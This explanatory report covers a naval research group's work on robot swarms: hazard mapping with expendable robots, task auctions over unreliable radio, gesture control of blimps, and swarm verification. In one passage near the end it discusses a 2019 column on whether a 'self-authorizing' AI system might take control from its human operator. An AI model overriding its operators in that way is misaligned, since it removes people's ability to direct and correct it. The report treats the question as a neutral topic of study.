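With three or more robots per round, the network reduced losses by 67 to 94 per cent. It lost fewer robots to deadlier hazards, probably because a robot's survival is then stronger evidence that its route is safe. Sending seven robots at once maps the hazards in fewer rounds than sending three, but loses more robots.

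The reason for such a large gain is not obvious. On a route that visits no cell twice, the older equation already gives the correct probability for each cell after a loss, provided the cells were independent beforehand, as in the three-cell example. The improvement may come from routes that revisit cells, or from differences between the two programs. A test on simple routes with known answers would help settle this.

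All of these results come from simulations. The methods assume that hazards stay in place, which would not hold for a patrol boat, and that a hazard in one cell does not affect the odds of one in the next, which would not hold for mines laid in a line. They also require estimates of how often hazards destroy robots and how often robots break down. They assume that robots follow their routes exactly, although Kuhlman's work on ocean currents shows how hard this can be at sea. The assumption that robots are expendable has received more attention, and Otte Lab's *Publications* page lists a 2024 paper by McGuire, Otte and Sofge on how to value losses in a fleet.

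### Auctions with missing messages

Many teams have a radio link that works some of the time. They can use it to divide up work by auction, with robots bidding on tasks and an auctioneer assigning them. A task might be visiting a place, and a robot's bid might be the distance it would have to travel. *Auctions for Multi-Robot Task Allocation in Communication Limited Environments* (Otte, Kuhlman and Sofge, 2020) compares six types of auction over links that range from perfect to useless.

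In a parallel auction, the auctioneer offers all the tasks at once and gives each to its best bidder. A sequential auction offers one task at a time, so robots can take earlier wins into account when they bid. A combinatorial auction accepts bids on bundles of tasks, which helps when two tasks are close together, but even ten tasks make 1,023 possible bundles. In a G-Prim auction, each robot bids on its best remaining task, the auctioneer awards one task to the best bidder, and the process repeats. The other two types run an auction over several rounds.

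A lost bid can result in a less suitable robot getting the task. If the award message is lost, the winner never sets out. The winner must also confirm the award, and if that confirmation is lost, the auctioneer visits the location too, duplicating the work. If each message has an 80 per cent chance of arriving, 0.8 × 0.2 = 16 per cent of awarded tasks are duplicated. This share peaks at 25 per cent when half of all messages arrive, and falls as the link gets either better or worse.

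Otte, Kuhlman and Sofge simulated independent message losses and losses that came in bursts, and they also flew real quadrotor drones. They judged the auctions by several goals, including the total distance travelled and the longest distance travelled by any one robot. Many of the auctions performed about equally well over a perfect link, but they got worse in different ways as messages were lost, and the best auction depended on the quality of the link.

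G-Prim and its repeated version did relatively well when communication was poor, probably because a task stays on offer until a robot wins it. A robot whose bid is lost can bid again in the next round, whereas a sequential auction offers each task only once.

Auctions with several rounds also improved when the auctioneer resent the names of earlier winners. If 20 per cent of messages are lost at random, a single repeat reduces the chance of missing an award to 4 per cent. The benefit is smaller when losses come in bursts, because one burst can block both messages.

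A team that expects a poor link should therefore consider using G-Prim and repeating the results in every round. If the link turns out to be good, the team loses little, because the auctions then perform similarly. But G-Prim awards only one task per round, so it needs more radio traffic than a one-round parallel auction, a drawback for a team trying to stay hidden. All six auctions also depend on an auctioneer, and a team that loses it needs a way to replace it. Researchers at the University of Maryland, working without Sofge, have since developed two algorithms for teams that can barely communicate. The university's *New algorithms for multi-robot systems in low communication situations* gives two possible uses: assigning tasks to stealthy robots already in the field, and doing so while an enemy jams the radio.

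## How do people direct and check these robots, and has the Navy used the work?

In the search methods described so far, a person sets the goals before the robots leave and then waits for them to return. Sofge's group also studied human-swarm interaction, which is how a person commands a swarm and understands what it is doing. A person cannot steer 30 robots individually, so a useful command has to apply to the whole group.

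### Changing a formation by gesture

In 2018, Lofaro and Sofge used a smartwatch as a joystick for blimps with two propellers. The watch sent a forward command x and a turning command y, whose largest possible values were X and Y. The software then set the power of each propeller:

left power = x/X + y/Y

right power = x/X − y/Y

At half of full forward and a fifth of full turn, the left propeller runs at 0.7 and the right at 0.3, so the blimp curves right.

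An operator using a joystick still has to steer. In *Case-Based Gesture Interface for Multiagent Formation Control*, Srivastava, Lofaro and colleagues (2020) replaced the joystick with arm gestures that each call for a formation. (Divya Srivastava, then a student employee at NRL, is not the Srivastava who wrote the papers on path-based sensors.) A sharp upward movement makes the blimps form a vertical line, 1.5 metres apart. A sharp movement to the right makes them form a horizontal line with the same spacing. A raised hand makes them hold their positions.

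The watch measures the wrist's acceleration and sends a reading to a server 20 times a second. The server keeps the latest 50 readings, which cover 2.5 seconds, and compares them with a stored template for each gesture. To make the templates, the researchers recorded one person repeating each gesture 40 times. They trained a statistical model on each set of recordings and used it to generate an ideal version of the gesture.

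The comparison uses the correlation coefficient, a standard measure of how closely two series of numbers rise and fall together:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

Here x stands for the live readings, y for the template, and x̄ and ȳ for their averages. Two series with the same shape give r = 1, and unrelated ones give a value near 0. The server accepts a gesture if r is above 0.6. Because r depends only on shape, a gentle movement can match as well as a forceful one, but a slow one may not, because it spreads the shape over a longer time.

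The researchers chose the threshold of 0.6 by experiment. With a higher threshold, the server raised fewer false alarms for the two formation gestures but missed more real ones. For a stop command, a miss is probably worse than a false alarm, so a practical system might need a lower threshold for "freeze" than for the other gestures.

Srivastava, Lofaro and colleagues first demonstrated the system with one blimp, which followed the operator around a room, stopped when she raised her hand, and stayed there while she walked away. They then had three blimps form vertical and horizontal lines on command, and used motion-capture cameras to confirm that the blimps had reached the right places.

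The researchers described recognition accuracy as relatively high, but their accuracy table covers only the two formation gestures and the absence of a gesture. It omits "freeze", the command that matters most in an emergency. The templates came from one person, and the researchers left tests with several operators, at different distances and arm speeds, for later. They expected control over a swarm's shape to improve its performance on real tasks, but did not measure this.

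The three blimps were also not a swarm in the strict sense, because they did not work out the formation among themselves. The server collected their positions from the cameras, gave each blimp a place in the formation and planned its path. The experiment still shows that one person can command several robots with a simple movement. A decentralised version would have to pass the command from robot to robot, and some robots might receive it late or not at all.

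Other researchers had already used wearable devices to command swarms. In *Multi-Operator Gesture Control of Robotic Swarms Using Wearable Devices*, Nagavalli, Chandarana and colleagues (2017) designed a gesture interface for people who work alongside a swarm. The NRL team described its own paper as, to its knowledge, the first attempt to change a swarm's shape by gesture.

Later systems gave the operator more information and protection. *Multi-Domain Human-Robot Interfaces* (Abdi, 2024), a University of Maryland dissertation, describes a system that combined gesture control of small quadrotor drones with a vest that let the wearer feel where the centre of the swarm was. The drones also moved out of the way when the operator walked through them. Like the NRL system, this one relied on motion capture indoors. For outdoor use, Abdi built "smart binoculars" that let an operator pick a place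 in view and send drones there. *Gesture-Controlled Aerial Robot Formation for Human-Swarm Interaction in Safety Monitoring Applications* (Krátký, Silano and colleagues, 2024) presents a system that uses gestures to control a team of drones monitoring a worker's safety.

### Locating robots without cameras on the walls

Outside the laboratory, robots and people need another way to find one another. The group proposed a local positioning system (LPS), which gives their positions relative to one another instead of to fixed points in a room. An operator would learn, for example, that a robot is five metres ahead and two to the left.

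Lofaro, Taylor and colleagues (2017), in *Wearable interactive display for the local positioning system (LPS)*, linked LPS to a wearable display. The group used the same model of smartwatch to show an operator the swarm's formation, so the watch could carry information both to and from the operator. A 2019 paper by Taylor, Ward, Sofge and Lofaro presented LPS for teams of identical robots, teams of different robots, teams of robots and people, and swarms.

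Many systems of this kind measure the distance between each pair of robots by timing radio signals. These distances give the shape of the group but not the direction it faces, so the robots also need a compass or another shared reference. They also cannot keep radio silence, which is a serious drawback for the missions described in the previous section.

In 2020 the gesture experiments still used motion capture, and Srivastava, Lofaro and colleagues listed replacing it with LPS as future work. Combining gesture control with LPS would have let a person direct blimps in an ordinary building or outdoors, but the group does not appear to have demonstrated the combination publicly.

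### What people notice about a swarm

The NRL experiments tested whether robots could respond to a person, while a British and German team studied how people judge a swarm. In *Warmth and Competence in the Swarm*, Miyauchi, Groß and Chen (2026) simulated ten small robots searching a square arena for a hidden target area. A robot that found the target kept exploring for a set time while broadcasting the target's location to its neighbours, then went to the target. The researchers varied the robots' speed, the distance they kept from one another and the length of the broadcast to create 125 teams. The teams took between 13 and 103 seconds to finish.

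Ninety people each watched 15 teams and rated them from 1 to 7 for warmth (how friendly or cooperative they seemed), for competence, and as possible teammates. Teams with longer broadcasts seemed warmer, and teams that spread out more seemed more competent. Speed made no significant difference to either rating. The effects were modest. The published estimates imply that going from no broadcast to the longest one, 16 seconds, adds about 0.7 points of warmth, and that going from the smallest spacing to the largest adds about 0.6 points of competence.

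The observers' preferences depended much more on their impressions of a team than on how fast it finished the task. On a common scale, the effect on preference was 0.92 for perceived competence, 0.74 for perceived warmth and only 0.12 for speed. Part of this gap may come from the method, because each observer rated competence, warmth and preference one after another, and someone who likes a team may rate it highly on everything. Even so, an operator's confidence in a swarm seems to be a poor measure of its performance.

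In a second experiment, 16 people each controlled one robot in the swarm from a keyboard while the other nine acted on their own. They could steer their robot, share the target's position and send the robot to it. Miyauchi and colleagues report that the robots' behaviour again affected how warm and competent people found them. Each operator was a member of the swarm and could influence only nearby robots, whereas the NRL operator commands all the blimps from outside. The British and German study involved far more people than the NRL demonstrations but no real robots, so neither shows how well an ordinary sailor would manage a real swarm.

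### Why a swarm is hard to verify

Verification means checking that a system meets its requirements. For a swarm, the requirement usually concerns the whole group, such as "leave no part of this area unwatched for more than ten minutes". But the program runs on each robot and deals only with that robot's surroundings. Sofge told Eichner that getting useful behaviour from a swarm means working out what program to give each robot. Checking that every robot follows its program correctly therefore does not show that the group will do its job.

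In Cai and Sofge's simulations of site selection, for example, a hurried swarm sometimes split between two sites even though each robot followed its rule, so the failure appeared only at the level of the group. A swarm may also complete its task with several of its robots broken down.

Engineers can exhaustively test only the smallest swarms. If each of 30 robots could be in only ten different situations, the group would have 10³⁰ possible combinations. Engineers can test a sample of these, but that gives limited assurance. A swarm that fails in 3 per cent of missions would still get through 100 trials without a failure about 5 per cent of the time, because 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a swarm fails less than once in 1,000 missions, engineers would need about 3,000 trials without a failure.

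These figures apply only if the trials resemble real missions. Small changes in conditions can have large effects, as when clusters suddenly broke apart in the physicomimetic simulations. Tests with only stronger forces would not have revealed that risk.

A mathematical proof can cover every case, but only for a model of the robots. The equations for swarms with delays predicted the patterns fairly well, yet in one experiment the real drone could not keep up with its simulated partners. A human operator adds more uncertainty, because the swarm must also behave acceptably when the operator is late, mistaken or misunderstood.

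Sofge listed verification among his main research areas and helped organise workshops on it. According to his CV, hosted by the University of Maryland, around 2020 he was editing a book called *Verification of Autonomous Systems* with Signe Redfield, John Sustersic and Mae Seto. The editors expected Springer to publish it in early 2021. It is unclear whether the book came out or what methods it would have proposed.

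The Office of Naval Research (ONR) funded his project on hostile environments from 2020 to 2022. The project's title refers to "experimentally verified" path planning, but the results published since then on searches with path-based sensors come from simulations. They compare planners and do not guarantee how a real team would perform.

### Sofge on autonomy and control

The gesture paper, which Sofge co-wrote, distinguishes between robots as tools and robots as teammates. Its long-term aim is a close team of people and robots in which the operator can still change the robots' goals at any time. Sofge also wanted each robot in a swarm to make its own decisions. Both are possible if the person sets the group's goals and the robots decide how to move.

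*Will a Self-Authorizing AI-Based System Take Control from a Human Operator?* (Sofge, Lawless and Mittu, 2019) raised the possibility of a machine overriding the person operating it. It appeared in a regular *AI Magazine* column on AI Bets, an online forum for predictions about AI that a judge could settle clearly when they came due. The forum encouraged bets with rigorous arguments and discouraged any too vague to evaluate.

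A "self-authorizing" system would presumably have to decide for itself that it was entitled to take control. A car that brakes automatically before a collision already takes some control from its driver, but people decided in advance that it may do so. To settle a bet on this, a judge would need to know how much control counts, whether permission given in advance rules a case out, and the deadline. No outcome appears to be public.

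Between 2016 and 2020, Sofge, William Lawless and Ranjeev Mittu edited five books, some with other editors, on trust, context and cooperation between people and machines. Sofge co-wrote the introduction to one of them, *Autonomy and Artificial Intelligence: A Threat or Savior?* (2017), and, with Lawless, a chapter of evaluations. The book collects work by many authors, so its arguments are not necessarily his.

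Lawless is the first author of most of his papers with Sofge on the theory of teams. These papers apply ideas from thermodynamics, quantum theory and game theory to describe how teams and organisations work, as titles such as "A thermodynamics of teams" indicate. Physicomimetics also uses ideas from physics, but its forces are instructions that a robot calculates and follows, so researchers can test them directly on robots. The swarm experiments described earlier do not depend on Lawless's theory and provide no evidence for or against it.

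### From funded research to Navy use

The group had several military uses in mind. Eichner lists protecting an asset, covering an area, reconnaissance and moving in formation, and says Sofge wanted to understand defensive and offensive uses of swarms. Sofge's project list also includes surveillance, landmine detection, and search and rescue in "unpredictable contested environments", the subject of an ONR project in 2016 and 2017. From 2018 to 2020, the US Naval Academy also funded a project called "Squad With Autonomous Teammates Challenge".

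Funding shows that a Navy organisation wanted the research, but not that the research produced equipment for sailors. The publicly known results of the MANTISS project, for instance, are planning methods, simulations and experiments.

The group and its collaborators demonstrated some methods on real machines. They flew 30 blimps together, commanded three by gesture and tested task auctions on quadrotor drones. Other NRL researchers made small boats form patterns in a tank. These tests took place under controlled conditions, and many depended on motion-capture cameras or a central computer. No comparable demonstration of protecting an asset, one of the missions Eichner lists, appears to be public.

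There is no public evidence that the Navy has fielded a swarm or robot team based on the group's work. The Navy may have done so secretly, or engineers elsewhere in the Navy could have adopted the group's published algorithms without saying so. However, the group relied on indoor positioning, which suggests that its swarms still needed much engineering before they could work at sea.

Other parts of the Navy have since moved closer to operational use. The U.S. Navy's *Navy Successfully Demonstrates Swarm Mission Planning Tech* (2025) describes software from the Naval Air Warfare Center Aircraft Division, which worked with another Navy centre at Carderock. The software simulates thousands of combinations of drones, sensors and arrangements to find the best one for a mission. The Navy used it in a port security exercise in August 2024, and in June 2025 the lead developer called it ready for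 wider use. It helps people choose and arrange vehicles before a mission, whereas most of Sofge's research concerned what robots do during one. The announcement mentions no connection with his group.

In September 2026 the Navy opened a centre in Virginia to develop tactics for uncrewed vehicles, train sailors to use them and test new equipment. A separate office handles purchasing (Seapower Magazine, *U.S. Navy Establishes Robotic and Autonomous Systems Warfighting Development Center*, 2026). Admiral Daryl Caudle, the head of the Navy, wrote that its laboratories and commands had experimented for years, often in isolation from one another. He wanted to judge success by usable combat power instead of the number of prototypes (Harper, *Navy creates warfighting development center in Virginia*, 2026).

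The new centre will test vehicles against realistic threats, including in places where communication is poor or impossible. Sofge's group designed many of its methods for such places, but neither report on the centre mentions the group or any plan to use its work.
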